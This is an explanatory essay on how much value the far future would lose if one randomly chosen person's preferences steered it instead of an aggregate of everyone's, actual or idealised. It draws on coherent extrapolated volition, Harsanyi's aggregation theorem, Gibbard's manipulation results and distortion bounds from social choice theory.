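# One person's desires or everyone's: how much value the future loses, with actual and with idealised preferences

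## The comparison and the standard by which value is lost

The comparison between one person's desires and everyone's is a thought experiment in moral philosophy. In it, the far future is settled either by the wishes of one person, chosen at random from everyone alive, or by a combined judgement built from everyone's desires. The aim is to work out how much value the first future loses compared with the second, and whether the answer changes if people can learn and think before anyone acts on their wishes. Writers on advanced artificial intelligence raised the problem because a capable enough AI system could carry out somebody's wishes on an enormous scale, but the problem is about people and what they want.

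"Steering the future" here means that the person's wishes stay in force indefinitely, with no rivals to buy off and no successor to undo them. It also means controlling far more resources than one life could use up, usually whole galaxies. Oliver Habryka, who runs the web forum LessWrong, argues in a 2026 essay, *Vladimir Putin’s CEV is probably not that bad*, that a ruler who no longer has to reward cronies, crush rivals and fake elections may behave quite differently from the same man fighting to stay in power. So the history of dictatorship is weaker evidence about the one-person future than it looks. The scale of the resources matters just as much, because somebody who could satisfy every personal want with a sliver of them still has to decide what, if anything, to do with the rest.

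### Four cases

Suppose five friends are choosing a restaurant. Three mildly prefer the pizzeria, and two strongly prefer the curry house. They could draw straws and go where the winner chooses. This rule, which picks one person at random and follows that person's first choice, is called a random dictatorship. Or they could combine all five preferences, taking some account of how strong each one is, and end up at the curry house. A single ranking of the options, built from everyone's preferences by a stated rule, is called an aggregate.

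The other distinction is between actual and idealised preferences. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, illustrates it with Fred, who wants a diamond and has to choose between two boxes. He asks for box A because he guesses that the diamond is there, but it is in box B. His actual preference, the one he has with his present knowledge and errors, is for box A. His idealised preference, the one he would have after some specified process of learning, clear thinking and reflection, is for box B. Fred lacks only one fact, but idealising wishes about the far future would take much more work, and people disagree about what the process should be.

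Put the two distinctions together and there are four cases. Suppose that, unknown to the five friends, the pizzeria's oven broke down this morning.

| | Actual preferences | Idealised preferences |
|---|---|---|
| **One random person** | The straw-winner names a restaurant on what she now believes | The straw-winner gets the restaurant she would name if she knew about the oven |
| **Aggregate** | The group weighs the wishes that the five arrived with | The group weighs the wishes that the five would have if they all knew about the oven |

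In the right-hand column all five want curry, so it makes no difference who wins the draw. Dinner is an easy case because one fact resolves the whole disagreement. Whether reflection does anything similar for people's larger disagreements is contested.

### Where the question came from

Yudkowsky asked what goal anyone should give a superintelligent AI. He proposed coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), under which the AI should act on "our wish if we knew more, thought faster", were closer to the people we would like to be, and had grown up further together. It should do so only where those wishes cohere. Coherence depends on how strong and clear the wishes are as well as how many people share them, so a slight, muddled preference of 60% of humanity might lose to a strong, clear preference of 10%. It also takes more agreement to steer the future towards a particular outcome than to rule one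 out.

Most of Yudkowsky's reasons for extrapolating everyone's wishes, rather than the simpler option of one person's, have little to do with how good the resulting future would be. He argues that the programmers deserve no larger vote than anybody else, and that a plan including all of humanity gives no faction a motive to fight over the initial design. He also argues that a collective procedure can later hand decisions over to individuals, whereas starting by granting each individual a separate wish cannot be undone. Somebody could accept all these reasons, which concern fairness, peace and caution, and still think that a single person's idealised wishes would lead to a future almost as good.

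Samantha Atkins, one of Yudkowsky's correspondents, came close to the present question when she suggested that a rare individual's vision might be a much better goal than the collective one. Yudkowsky replied by asking where "better" comes from. He argued that any procedure for finding the wisest person needs a definition of wisdom, which has to come from the judgement of existing people. If the programmers supply their own definition, they have taken over the world by proxy. He also asked why we shouldn't extrapolate everyone, if even the best people would need extrapolating before anyone could trust them.

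That is a decent argument against appointing a sage, but it does not show that the aggregate's future would be better than the sage's, and it does not address the case in which the choice is made by lottery. The philosopher Nick Bostrom brought CEV to a wider audience in *Superintelligence* (2014), in a chapter on how to choose the criteria by which an AI makes choices. He discussed it alongside rival proposals, including one that appeals directly to moral truth.

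The aggregate in the table is a more demanding standard than CEV because it ranks every possible future and takes the top one. Arbital's later summary, *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, describes CEV as acting only to the extent that most existing people would predictably want the same things. Yudkowsky guessed that CEV should aim for "good enough", a kind of emergency first aid, and leave the rest of the future for people to decide. He also allowed that humanity might not want anything coherent, in which case the system should shut down. An estimate of what the world loses by missing out on the aggregate therefore may not hold for CEV.

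### A zero, a one and a formula

To say that a future loses 30% of the value, we need to define what losing all of it would mean. Let $V$ be the value of a future, with $V = 0$ for an empty universe, where nobody exists and nothing that matters happens, and $V = 1$ for the future that the aggregate of idealised preferences would choose.

The aggregate of actual preferences then has its own value, $A$, which has to be determined. The set-up doesn't guarantee that $A$ is below 1, even though reflection might be expected to improve people's preferences. Suppose that value is total happiness, and that people would prefer a quiet, thinly settled cosmos after reflection but would keep having children without it. Then $A$ is above 1. If reflection changes nothing important, $A$ equals 1.

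The loss from handing the future to one random person is

$$L = 1 - \frac{E[V_{\text{one}}]}{V_{\text{agg}}}$$

where $E[V_{\text{one}}]$ is the average value of the one-person future over everybody whom the lottery might pick, each with the same chance, and $V_{\text{agg}}$ is the value of the aggregate's future. In the idealised pair of cases $V_{\text{agg}}$ is 1, so the loss is simply one minus the average. In the actual pair, $V_{\text{agg}}$ is $A$.

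In the dinner example, going hungry counts as zero for each friend. Each of the three pizza-lovers would get 6 points from pizza and 5 from curry, while each of the other two would get nothing from pizza and 8 from curry. Pizza totals 18 points and curry 31, so curry is the better choice in aggregate. Drawing straws yields pizza three times in five, for an average of $0.6 \times 18 + 0.4 \times 31 = 23.2$ points. The loss is $1 - 23.2/31$, or about 25%.

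A loss can also exceed 100%. Suppose nine out of ten people would each produce a future worth 0.8, and the tenth would produce a horrible one worth −10. The average is $(9 \times 0.8 - 10)/10 = -0.28$, so the loss is 128%. An empty universe would be better than this lottery, even though nine draws in ten turn out well. Without the tenth person, the loss would be only 20%.

Equal percentage losses can involve very different amounts of value. If the aggregate of everyone's actual preferences is worth 0.05 and a random person's actual preferences are worth 0.03, the loss is 40%. If the aggregate of idealised preferences is worth 1 and a random person's idealised preferences are worth 0.6, the loss is also 40%, but twenty times as much value is lost. Idealisation can therefore matter even if it does not change the percentage loss.

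Second, the formula works only if the aggregate's future is better than nothing. Suppose the aggregate's future is worth −1 and the random person's is worth −2. The ratio is 2, so the loss comes out as −1, which would mean a gain, even though the random person's future is worse. In such cases we have to use the plain difference between the two values instead.

### Whose standard?

The numbers so far were not based on any particular standard of value. We need a standard to value one future at 0.8 and another at −10, and the choice of standard can decide the comparison before we look at any facts about human desires. There are four serious candidates.

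Total welfare, the easiest standard to state, adds up how well life goes for every being that ever exists, and people's desires count only through their effect on that sum. On this standard the aggregate has no built-in advantage, since humanity might not want to maximise welfare. Suppose that the idealised aggregate would fill a fifth of the reachable galaxies with happy beings and leave the rest wild, and that this future scores 1. A committed utilitarian (someone who holds that total welfare is all that matters) would fill them all, which scores 5. If one person in a hundred is like this and everyone else's future would score 0.8, the average is 0.842. Because these few people want what the standard measures, they cut the average loss from 20% to about 16%.

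The essay *CEV: a utilitarian critique* compares promoting CEV to promoting democracy or free speech, which is a good thing to do, but someone with a more specific cause will usually achieve more by promoting that cause directly. The essay adds that CEV might even be bad on balance if it reduced the chance of a universe full of paperclips, the stock example of what an AI with a pointless goal would produce, because such a universe might contain far less suffering than one that humanity runs. For an evaluator who weighs suffering that heavily, the aggregate may score below zero, and then the loss formula no longer applies.

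Another possible standard is the aggregate's own ranking. By this standard, the aggregate's choice is always at least as good as any individual's. Let $U$ represent the aggregate's ranking in numbers, let $x^*$ be the future it ranks first, and let $x_i$ be the future that person $i$ would choose. Since the aggregate could also have chosen $x_i$, $U(x_i) \le U(x^*)$ for every person, and so the average of $U(x_i)$ over all persons cannot exceed $U(x^*)$ either. This holds by construction, whether humanity is wise or demented, so we cannot infer from it that the aggregate's future is any good.

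The size of the loss is still informative on this standard, because a random person's choice might score 0.95 or 0.01 on the aggregate's scale. A ranking alone can't supply those scores, because it doesn't show how far apart the options are. The rule therefore has to compare the strength of different people's preferences as well as their order, as the restaurant points did and as Yudkowsky's remarks about strong and muddled preferences also require. Different ways of comparing strengths will give different losses.

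The guarantee also does not apply to comparisons between columns of the table. Judged by the idealised ranking, a typical person's idealised preferences could do better than the aggregate of everyone's actual preferences. For example, the first might be worth 0.7 and the second 0.3.

A third answer is that the person making the comparison can use their own idealised values. Yudkowsky denied that humanity's extrapolated wishes have any moral authority over a person who disagrees with them, and said that he would feel no obligation to move his opinions towards those wishes. In the essay *Value is Fragile* he argued that any criterion for calling one future better than another exists physically in human brains, including the criterion of people who say that the future should go its own way. Someone who looks forward to strange and wonderful alien civilisations, for example, is applying a human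 taste for the strange and wonderful.

*Value is Fragile* also claims that a future without detailed inheritance from human values would contain almost nothing of value. Yudkowsky's example is a mind that has nearly all of our values but lacks boredom, so it replays a single excellent experience until the end of time. This doesn't settle how much value would be lost in a future shaped by one person's desires, because a random person does inherit human values, including boredom. The argument applies to that future only if the differences between people are large enough to cause a similar loss of value, and the essay doesn't argue that they are.

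If the evaluator's own standard measures value, a future built from everyone's preferences can score lower than one built from a single person's, most obviously the evaluator's. Habryka's essay uses this standard. He thinks a future built from Putin's idealised preferences would probably be good compared with an empty universe, but less good, for him, than one built from his own. Both can be true if an empty universe scores zero and the Putin future scores somewhere between that and Habryka's own.

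Whether a *random* person can beat the aggregate on this standard depends on how many people share the evaluator's values and how badly those values fare in the combination. Yudkowsky worried that only 20% of people might turn out to care about niceness after extrapolation, and that the other 80% might combine to write rules letting anyone with computing power do whatever they liked with it, including creating innocent minds and torturing them. Suppose the evaluator is one of the nice 20% and still finds the aggregate's future better than nothing, so that its value can be set at 1. If a future run by one of the 80% is worth 0.2, the lottery beats the aggregate when a future run by one of the nice people is worth more than 4.2, because $0.2 \times 4.2 + 0.8 \times 0.2 = 1$. That condition is demanding, but not absurd if the majority's rules are bad enough.

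The last candidate is a moral truth that holds whatever anyone thinks or wants. Moral realism is the belief that such truths exist. According to a reader's summary of his chapter, *Superintelligence* (2020), Bostrom considered an alternative to CEV: telling a superintelligent system to do what is morally right, on the grounds that it would be better than we are at working out what that is. If it could find no suitable truths, it would go back to CEV or shut itself down. The proposal makes sense only if what is morally right could differ from humanity's idealised wishes.

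The two could also coincide. Yudkowsky pointed out that if some moral argument would persuade any open-minded human who heard it, extrapolating people's preferences would reveal it, though he doubted that such an argument exists. If it does, each idealised person would also find it, and choosing a random person's preferences would lose little or no value. The two differ when only some people would see the truth, or when people would see it and not care. Then a person who both sees it and acts on it would produce a better future than an aggregate in which people with that conviction have to compromise with everyone else.

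MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, uses a different scale, on which 100% is the best feasible future, roughly what humanity would achieve if things went as well as in the luckiest one case in ten thousand. He thinks humanity is likely to survive this century, but expects a surviving future to reach less than 10% on this scale. His figure is for the future we should expect, not for an aggregate of idealised preferences. But if, for illustration, the aggregate also reached 10%, a person whose wishes happened to lead to the best feasible future would score 10 on the scale where the aggregate scores 1.

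This discussion also applies for readers who do not believe in moral truths. MacAskill observes that where a realist speaks of the correct moral view, an anti-realist can usually substitute the preferences they would have after an ideal process of reflection, which turns the fourth standard into the third. The arithmetic stays the same, but a realist holds that there is one correct figure for the loss, which all of us may have wrong, whereas on the anti-realist view two evaluators can arrive at 10% and 90% without either having made a mistake.

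### The average and the bad draw

The formula averages over everyone whom the lottery might pick, so it can give the same loss for populations with very different risks. In one population, every person might produce a future worth 0.5. In another, nine people in ten might produce 0.8 and the tenth −2.2. Both average 0.5, but the second population has a one-in-ten chance of producing something much worse than an empty universe, and since the lottery happens only once, later draws will not make up for it.

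Does that make the second lottery worse? For somebody who maximises expected value, no: any extra dread of the terrible outcome should already be inside the −2.2. Other theories of rational choice allow a person to give additional weight to the worst possibilities. Mogensen (2024) sets out a well-known version, risk-weighted expected utility. For a choice with two outcomes, it starts from the value of the worse one and adds the possible improvement, multiplied by a function $r$ of the probability $p$ of getting it:

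$$V_{\text{worse}} + r(p)\,(V_{\text{better}} - V_{\text{worse}})$$

With $r(p) = p$ this is the ordinary average. A cautious person has an $r$ that shrinks probabilities, such as $r(p) = p^2$. The second lottery is then worth $-2.2 + 0.81 \times 3.0 = 0.23$, while the first is still worth 0.5. Two evaluators who value the second lottery at 0.5 and 0.23 can agree on every fact about the population and still disagree about whether to accept it.

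Arguments about named individuals concern single draws and need separate handling. One commenter under Habryka's essay put the expected value of Putin controlling an extremely powerful AI below that of human extinction, which means a loss above 1 for that draw. Habryka replied that he was more than 90% confident of a good outcome in Putin's case. Neither figure is an estimate of $E[V_{\text{one}}]$, because a head of state is not a randomly chosen person.

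## One person's actual preferences against the sum of everyone's

Suppose that everybody has to share one future, and that whoever chooses it goes by what people want now, errors included. Drawing a name is then easy, but the aggregate needs a rule for turning billions of wishes into one ranking. The usual proposal is to give each person a utility for every possible future, meaning a number that grows with how much the person wants it, and then to add up the numbers. (Dividing the galaxies among people, instead of choosing one future for all of them, changes the result a lot and comes later.)

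### Why add?

The best-known argument for adding comes from the economist John Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*. It concerns choices between lotteries, such as a coin flip between a crowded cosmos and a wild one, and it has three premises:

1. Each person's preferences between lotteries obey the axioms of expected utility theory. Roughly, the person can compare any two lotteries, the comparisons are consistent, no outcome is infinitely better than another, and mixing the same extra possibility into two lotteries never reverses a preference. We can then find utilities $u_i(x)$ such that person $i$ always prefers the lottery with the higher average utility.
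2. The aggregate's preferences between lotteries obey the same axioms, so the aggregate has a utility function $U$ of its own.
3. Whenever every person is indifferent between two lotteries, the aggregate is indifferent too.

It follows that

$$U(x) = a_1u_1(x) + a_2u_2(x) + \dots + a_nu_n(x) + b$$

for some fixed weights $a_i$ and a constant $b$. If the aggregate also sides with anyone who has a preference when nobody has the opposite one, we can take all the weights to be positive.

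In outline, the proof starts from premise 3, by which the aggregate's value for an option depends only on the list of everyone's utilities for it. If a coin flip decides between two futures, each person's utility for the flip is the average of their utilities for the two futures, and by premise 2 the aggregate's value for the flip is the average of its values for the two futures. So the function from lists of utilities to aggregate values has to map the average of two lists to the average of their aggregate values, and only a weighted sum plus a constant does that.

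A common objection to premise 2 is about fairness. If Ann's favourite future and Ben's are equally good in total, the sum is the same whether Ann gets her way or a coin toss decides, but many people think the coin toss is fairer. That is a reason to draw a name at random, but the fairness of the procedure doesn't change the value of the resulting future.

Actual preferences cause a different problem, because the theorem assumes that everyone agrees on the probabilities. Suppose a plan will fill the galaxies either with monasteries or with pleasure gardens. Ann's utilities are 1 for monasteries and −2 for gardens, Ben's are the reverse, and both give 0 to doing nothing. Ann is 90% sure that the plan will produce monasteries, so she expects $0.9 \times 1 - 0.1 \times 2 = 0.7$ from it. Ben is 90% sure of gardens, so he also expects 0.7. Both want the plan, yet their utilities add up to −1 whichever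 of them is right. Anyone who adds up actual preferences must therefore decide whether to add preferences about plans or about outcomes. Adding preferences about outcomes avoids the certain loss, but it means rejecting a plan that both people want.

### Putting people on one scale

Harsanyi's theorem doesn't specify how much weight each person's utility gets in the sum, and people's choices can't determine it. If we multiply all of Ann's utilities by ten, she still makes the same choices between lotteries, but she counts for ten times as much in the sum.

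In the restaurant example, the loss depends heavily on how the friends' points are scaled. Pizza totalled 18 points and curry 31, so drawing straws lost about 25%. If we multiply the three pizza-lovers' points by ten, none of the friends would choose differently, but pizza now totals 180 and curry 166. Pizza becomes the better choice, and drawing straws loses about 3%. If we instead scale the points so that each friend's add up to 1, curry is better again and the loss is about 31%.

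When Harsanyi wrote, economists of the Pareto school had already attacked the simple sum of comparable utilities on methodological grounds. Ng writes in *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* that many modern economists still reject comparisons of utility between people. Ng defends these comparisons, partly by using the economist Francis Edgeworth's idea that the smallest increase in happiness a person can notice can serve as a common unit. This works reasonably well for comparing two people's pleasure in a meal, but much less well for wishes about the far future, because people also want things to happen long after their deaths, when they won't notice anything.

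Another option is to scale each person's utilities to add up to the same number, usually 1. This puts easily pleased people at a disadvantage. Someone who would be equally happy with any of a hundred futures gives each of them 0.01, while a fanatic who cares about only one future gives it 1. The scaling also depends on how finely we divide up the futures. If we split one of the hundred into two trivially different variants, the easily pleased person's utility for each of the other 99 drops a little.

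### The appeal of drawing a name

The great practical merit of random dictatorship is that nobody can gain by lying. A ballot affects the outcome only if it is drawn, and in that case the voter does best by having put their true favourite first.

Allan Gibbard (1977), in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, worked out which other rules share this merit. He considered rules in which voters rank a finite list of options without ties, and the rankings determine each option's probability of winning. He proved that if nobody can gain by submitting a false ranking, the rule must be a random mixture of simpler rules of two types: those in which only one voter's ballot counts, and those in which only two options, fixed in advance, can win. For example, one could draw two options at random and hold a majority vote between them.

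Such a vote may well select something that everybody thinks is worse than a third option. If we forbid this and there are at least three options, the only rules left are random mixtures of dictatorships, by a corollary that Gibbard credits to Hugo Sonnenschein. The mixture that gives every voter the same chance of being the dictator is random dictatorship. Letting voters report how strongly they feel, as well as their rankings, doesn't allow any other rules.

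Gibbard thought any mixture of the two types "grossly defective" as a way for a community to decide, and another of his corollaries shows why. Suppose Ann's utilities for three options are 1, 0.6 and 0, and Ben's are 0, 0.6 and 1. If they draw a ballot from a hat, each has an expected utility of 0.5. Both would rather have the middle option for certain, but the draw can never select it because it is nobody's first choice. Gibbard proved that if we also require that voters never unanimously prefer some other lottery to the one they get, the only remaining rule that gives voters no reason to lie is one where the same person always decides.

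In the thought experiment nobody has to collect ballots, so the lottery gets no credit for giving people no reason to lie, and only the value it loses matters. Gibbard's theorem is a bigger problem for the aggregate. Anyone who built an aggregate by asking people for their rankings, and wanted something better than a lottery over dictators, would have to either tolerate lying or sometimes choose a future that everyone thinks is worse than another.

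The theorem's restriction to rankings without ties also matters here, since many people may not care at all what happens in distant galaxies. In Gibbard's own counterexample, a dictator's "prime henchman" chooses among the options that the dictator likes equally well. Nobody can gain by lying, although two ballots count. But *The Impossibility of Extending Random Dictatorship to Weak Preferences* (2015) proves that no extension of random dictatorship to rankings with ties is both efficient and honest, even under a much weaker definition of honesty.

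### If disagreement works like distance

We can measure how much value drawing a name might lose by using distortion, which Procaccia and Rosenschein (2006) introduced in *The distortion of cardinal preferences in voting*. A voting rule's distortion is the largest ratio, across all possible populations, of the best available total utility to the total that the rule achieves. For a rule that uses chance, we take the average total over the draws. If the distortion is $D$, the rule loses at most $1 - 1/D$ of the best available total, so a distortion of 2 means a loss of at most 50%, and a distortion of 100 means a loss of at most 99%. These are worst cases, and a particular population may lose far less.

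The answer depends on what we assume about people's utilities. One popular assumption is that people and options are points in a space, like voters and candidates on a political map, and that an option is as bad for a person as it is far from them. Distances obey the triangle inequality, meaning a detour is never shorter than the direct route. *Randomized Social Choice Functions Under Metric Preferences* (Anshelevich and Postl, 2015) proved that, under this assumption, the total distance from everyone to a random person's favourite is on average at most $3 - 2/n$ times the total distance to the best option, where $n$ is the number of people.

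The derivation takes only a few lines. Let $d(i,x)$ be the distance from person $i$ to option $x$. Let $x^*$ be the option with the smallest total distance, let $C^*$ be that total, and let $f_i$ be person $i$'s favourite. Suppose the lottery picks Ann, who is person $i$, and consider Ben, who is person $j$. Ben's distance to Ann's favourite is no longer than a detour through $x^*$:

$$d(j,f_i) \le d(j,x^*) + d(x^*,f_i)$$

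The last leg is in turn no longer than a detour through Ann herself, so $d(x^*,f_i) \le d(i,x^*) + d(i,f_i)$. Ann is at least as close to her favourite as to $x^*$, which means that this leg is at most $2d(i,x^*)$. Therefore

$$d(j,f_i) \le d(j,x^*) + 2d(i,x^*)$$

Ann's own cost is at most $d(i,x^*)$, with nothing extra. Adding up Ann's cost and the costs of the $n-1$ others, we find that her favourite costs everyone together at most $C^* + 2(n-1)\,d(i,x^*)$. Finally, we average over all the people whom the lottery might have picked instead of Ann. The average of $d(i,x^*)$ is $C^*/n$, so

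$$E[\text{cost}] \le C^* + \frac{2(n-1)}{n}C^* = \left(3 - \frac{2}{n}\right)C^*$$

Anshelevich and Postl also give an example that reaches the limit. Options X and W are one unit apart, with 99 people exactly at X and one person about halfway between them, very slightly closer to W. The total distance from people to the chosen option is 0.5 for X and 99.5 for W. The lottery's expected total is $0.99 \times 0.5 + 0.01 \times 99.5 = 1.49$, which is 2.98 times the optimum. But 1.49 units spread over a hundred people is still very little, and the ratio is high only because X suits nearly everybody perfectly.

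A ruler who controls galaxies can presumably have exactly what she wants, which improves the bound. If every person's favourite lies at distance zero from them, then $d(x^*,f_i)$ is at most $d(i,x^*)$ instead of twice that, and the same steps give a bound of $2 - 2/n$. This is a special case of a more general bound by Anshelevich and Postl, which falls as people's favourites get closer to them relative to their second choices.

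Neither ratio is a loss yet, because the loss formula needs a zero point. Suppose that a future at distance $d$ from a person is worth $B - d$ to that person, so that an empty universe is as bad as a future at distance $B$. Let $c^*$ be the average distance to the best option. For a large population, the bounds become

$$L \le \frac{2c^*}{B-c^*} \qquad \text{or} \qquad L \le \frac{c^*}{B-c^*}$$

where the smaller bound applies if everyone's exact ideal is on offer. If the best option leaves people on average a tenth of the way towards an empty universe, the loss is at most 22%, or 11% with exact ideals. If it leaves them halfway there, the limits are 200% and 100%. So a small bound on the cost ratio makes the lottery harmless only if there is a compromise that most people like a lot.

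Researchers have since found rules that do better than random dictatorship using only rankings. A rule that doesn't use chance can't guarantee a ratio below 3. *Improving Randomized Metric Distortion to 2.1441* (Shah, 2026) shows why with an example in which two voters disagree about two options. Either option might be three times as bad as the other, and we can't tell which from the rankings. A coin flip between them lowers the ratio to 2. *Breaking the Metric Voting Distortion Barrier* (Charikar and colleagues, 2023) gave the first rule to get clearly below 3 for any number of voters and options, with a ratio of 2.753. According to *Stable Voting Rules on the Edge of Optimal Metric Distortion* (2026), an equal mixture of two rules reaches 2.5, and the proof is very simple. Shah has now reached 2.1441, with proofs he obtained with the help of a language model and then verified himself. No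 rule based on rankings can get below about 2.1126.

The ideal aggregate would have a ratio of exactly 1, because it uses the actual distances. These results are useful mainly for showing what the lottery leaves out. Charikar and colleagues point out that no rule can get clearly below 3 if it can select only options that are somebody's first choice. *Communication, Distortion, and Randomness in Metric Voting* (2019) shows that if voters report only their first choices, the best possible ratio approaches 3 as the number of options grows. Random dictatorship is therefore about as good as any rule that uses only first choices can be.

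### A hundred private favourites

Ignoring second choices can lose far more value than this. Suppose each of 100 people has a favourite outcome, such as a cosmos covered in monuments to them, that is worth 1 to them and 0 to everybody else. Suppose also that a compromise is worth 0.9 to everyone. Whoever wins the draw, the total value is 1, whereas the compromise would total $100 \times 0.9 = 90$. The loss is $1 - 1/90$, or about 99%.

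Alipour and Goyal (2026) use a general form of the same construction in *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting*. Each voter values their own favourite at 1, a shared compromise at $1-\varepsilon$, and every other option at 0. With $m$ options, the ratio approaches $(1-\varepsilon)(m-1)$ as the random error in voters' rankings goes to zero. Here there are 101 options and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, so the ratio is 90.

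The example doesn't depend on any contentious comparison between people. The lottery gives each person a 1% chance of an outcome worth 1, so its expected value to them is 0.01, while the compromise would give them 0.9. Everyone therefore prefers the compromise, and everyone expects the lottery to lose them the same 99% of the value, measured by their own utilities. Multiplying anyone's utilities by a positive number leaves the ratio of the compromise's value to the lottery's at 90.

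The loss can be large even if the compromise is poor. If the compromise is worth $c$ to each of $n$ people, the loss is $1 - 1/(cn)$. With eight billion people and a compromise worth only 0.01 to each, the lottery achieves one part in 80 million of the available total.

The survey *Distortion in Social Choice Problems* (2021) gives an upper limit on the loss under plurality voting, where the option with the most first choices wins. Suppose each person's utilities are at least zero and add up to 1. (Dividing all the numbers in the example by 1.9 puts it in this form without changing the ratio.) With $n$ voters and $m$ options, at least $n/m$ people must have put the winner first, and each of them values it at $1/m$ or more. The winner's total is therefore at least $n/m^2$, while no option's total can exceed $n$, so plurality's distortion is at most $m^2$.

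A refinement of this argument covers random dictatorship. Let $n_x$ be the number of people whose favourite is $x$, let $W$ be the best available total, and let $E$ be the lottery's average total. The lottery picks $x$ with probability $n_x/n$, and the people who put it first then receive at least $n_x/m$ between them. Adding this up over the options gives

$$E \ge \sum_x \frac{n_x}{n}\cdot\frac{n_x}{m} \ge \frac{n}{m^2}$$

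because a sum of squares is smallest when the favourites are spread evenly. There is another way to bound $E$. Let $s_x$ be what the people whose favourite is $x$ would together get from the best option. They get at least that much from $x$. Since nobody's utility is above 1, $s_x \le n_x$, and the $s_x$ add up to $W$. So

$$E \ge \sum_x \frac{n_x}{n}\,s_x \ge \frac{1}{n}\sum_x s_x^2 \ge \frac{W^2}{nm}$$

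The larger of two numbers is at least the square root of their product, so $E \ge W/(m\sqrt{m})$, and the distortion is at most $m\sqrt{m}$. In *Best of Both Distortion Worlds*, Gkatzelis, Latifian and Shah (2023) list $m\sqrt{m}$ as the distortion's exact growth rate, up to a constant factor. With 101 options, $m\sqrt{m}$ is about 1,015, so the loss could in principle be larger than in the example, up to about 99.9%.

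Even the best possible rule based on rankings has a distortion that grows like $\sqrt m$, where $m$ is the number of options. According to *Optimized Distortion and Proportional Fairness in Voting* (2022), the constant lies between ½ and 2, so with 101 options the worst-case ratio is between about 5 and 20. Much of this distortion comes from not knowing how strongly people feel, and it can shrink if rankings carry some of that information. Alipour and Goyal study voters who make random errors, more often between options they value about equally, so the rankings of a large crowd indirectly reveal how strong its preferences are. In that setting, random dictatorship's distortion still grows with the number of options, but the distortion of the Borda count, which awards an option points for every option ranked below it, does not.

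Requiring honesty doesn't alone explain the whole loss either. *Truthful Approximations to Range Voting* (Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen, 2013) gives a rule that leaves nobody a reason to lie and achieves at least on the order of $1/m^{3/4}$ of the best total. When there are many options, that is much better than the lottery's roughly $1/m$ in the case of private favourites. By Gibbard's corollary, a rule like this must sometimes choose an option that everyone thinks worse than another.

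### Which picture fits the far future

The hundred people in the example can't have the preferences they do if disagreement works like distance and everyone's exact ideal is one of the options. Let a person's distance to an option be 1 minus its utility to them. Ann is then 0 from her favourite, and she and Ben are each 0.1 from the compromise. By the triangle inequality, Ben is at most $0.1 + 0.1 + 0 = 0.2$ from Ann's favourite, so it must be worth at least 0.8 to him, but in the example it is worth 0. If it is worth 0.8 to everyone except Ann, the total is $1 + 99 \times 0.8 = 80.2$ and the loss falls from 99% to about 11%.

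This does rely on distances starting from zero. Suppose that even Ann's favourite falls 0.4 short of some unattainable ideal. Her distances are then 0.4 to her favourite and 0.5 to the compromise, while Ben's distance to her favourite is 1.4. These numbers satisfy the triangle inequality, and the loss is again 99%. But someone with the resources of whole galaxies shouldn't often have to settle for less than her ideal.

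If everyone's exact ideal future is available, the distance assumption means that when the future moves from the compromise to Ann's favourite, nobody else can lose more than Ann gains, which is $d(i,x^*)$. In the example, Ann gains 0.1 while everybody else loses 0.9. Which of the two pictures is right depends on whether people's favourite futures would give them a little more while making others lose a lot.

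For some wishes, this seems unlikely. Suppose people disagree about how much of the cosmos should stay wild, with ideals scattered between 30% and 50%. Each ideal would be a near miss for everybody else. But Gkatzelis and colleagues warn that the triangle inequality can fail even in the standard application of choosing where to put a public building. People may care about more than distance, such as whether the building is on their way to work, or the inconvenience may not grow in proportion to distance. The inequality can fail much more easily for wishes about the far future. Suppose Ann would be almost satisfied with a future in which every religion flourishes, but slightly prefers one with only her own. Moving to the future she prefers would be a small improvement for her, but it may remove nearly everything that mattered to a devout person of another faith. Wishes for wealth, status and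 descendants easily have the same structure, since a future built around one person isn't built around anyone else.

For actual preferences, then, the bound of 2 or 3 isn't a safe general guide, although it may hold for some of what people want. The private favourites are too pessimistic as a general guide, because hardly anybody would get literally nothing from a stranger's ideal world. Let $v$ be the average value, to everybody else, of a random person's favourite future, on a scale where each person's own favourite is worth 1 and an empty universe is worth 0. Let $c$ be the average value of the best compromise. The loss is

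$$L = 1 - \frac{1 + (n-1)v}{nc} \approx 1 - \frac{v}{c}$$

when $n$ is large, because one ruler's satisfaction hardly registers in a sum over billions of people. If $c$ is 0.9 and a stranger's ideal future is worth 0.6, the loss is about a third. If the stranger's future is worth 0.1, the loss is 89%.

A plausible reason to expect a high $v$ is that most of what people want for themselves, such as health, company and freedom from fear, takes almost no resources on the scale of a galaxy, so a ruler could grant it to everyone without noticeable loss to herself. Whether she would depends on how much of the cosmos she wants for her own projects. If Ann wants her monuments in one galaxy and is indifferent to what happens in the others, $v$ could be close to $c$, but if she wants them in every galaxy, it could be close to zero.

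## Dividing resources, sharing and trade

Ann's monuments are a problem for Ben only because they share one future. People could instead divide the cosmos among themselves. Suppose there are 100 people and 100 galaxies. In the lottery, one person gets all 100 galaxies, while in an equal split, each person gets one and does what they like with it. The arithmetic is the same for actual and idealised preferences.

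### When dividing makes no difference

Assume that value grows in proportion to resources, so two galaxies in Ann's hands are worth exactly twice as much as one. Assume also that what Ann does with her galaxies makes no difference to the value of Ben's. Let $v_i$ be the value of one galaxy in the hands of person $i$, and let $n$ people have $R$ galaxies between them. Then

$$E[V_{\text{one}}] = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i R\,v_i = \sum_i \frac{R}{n}\,v_i = V_{\text{split}}$$

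The first sum averages over possible rulers, each of whom would have everything, and the second adds up people who each have an equal share. The sums are equal, so the lottery loses no expected value compared with the split. This holds for any standard of value that satisfies the two assumptions, even if some of the $v_i$ are negative.

An equal split may not be the best use of the galaxies, though. If one person would create twice as much value per galaxy as anyone else, the total is highest when that person gets everything. So a lottery can do as well as an equal split and still fall far short of the best available future.

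Suppose, for example, that each of the hundred people with private favourites gets satisfaction in proportion to the share of the cosmos that carries their monuments. An equal split is then worth 0.01 to each person, the same as the expected value of the lottery. Splitting therefore recovers none of the 99% they lose by missing the compromise, and they can recover it only by reaching an agreement.

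### Equal averages, unequal risks

The lottery and the equal split tie only on average value. In the earlier population, nine people in ten would produce a future worth 0.8, and the tenth would produce one worth −2.2. If billions of such people split the galaxies equally, the result is worth 0.5 for certain. The cautious evaluator valued the lottery over the same people at only 0.23, so she considers the split more than twice as good.

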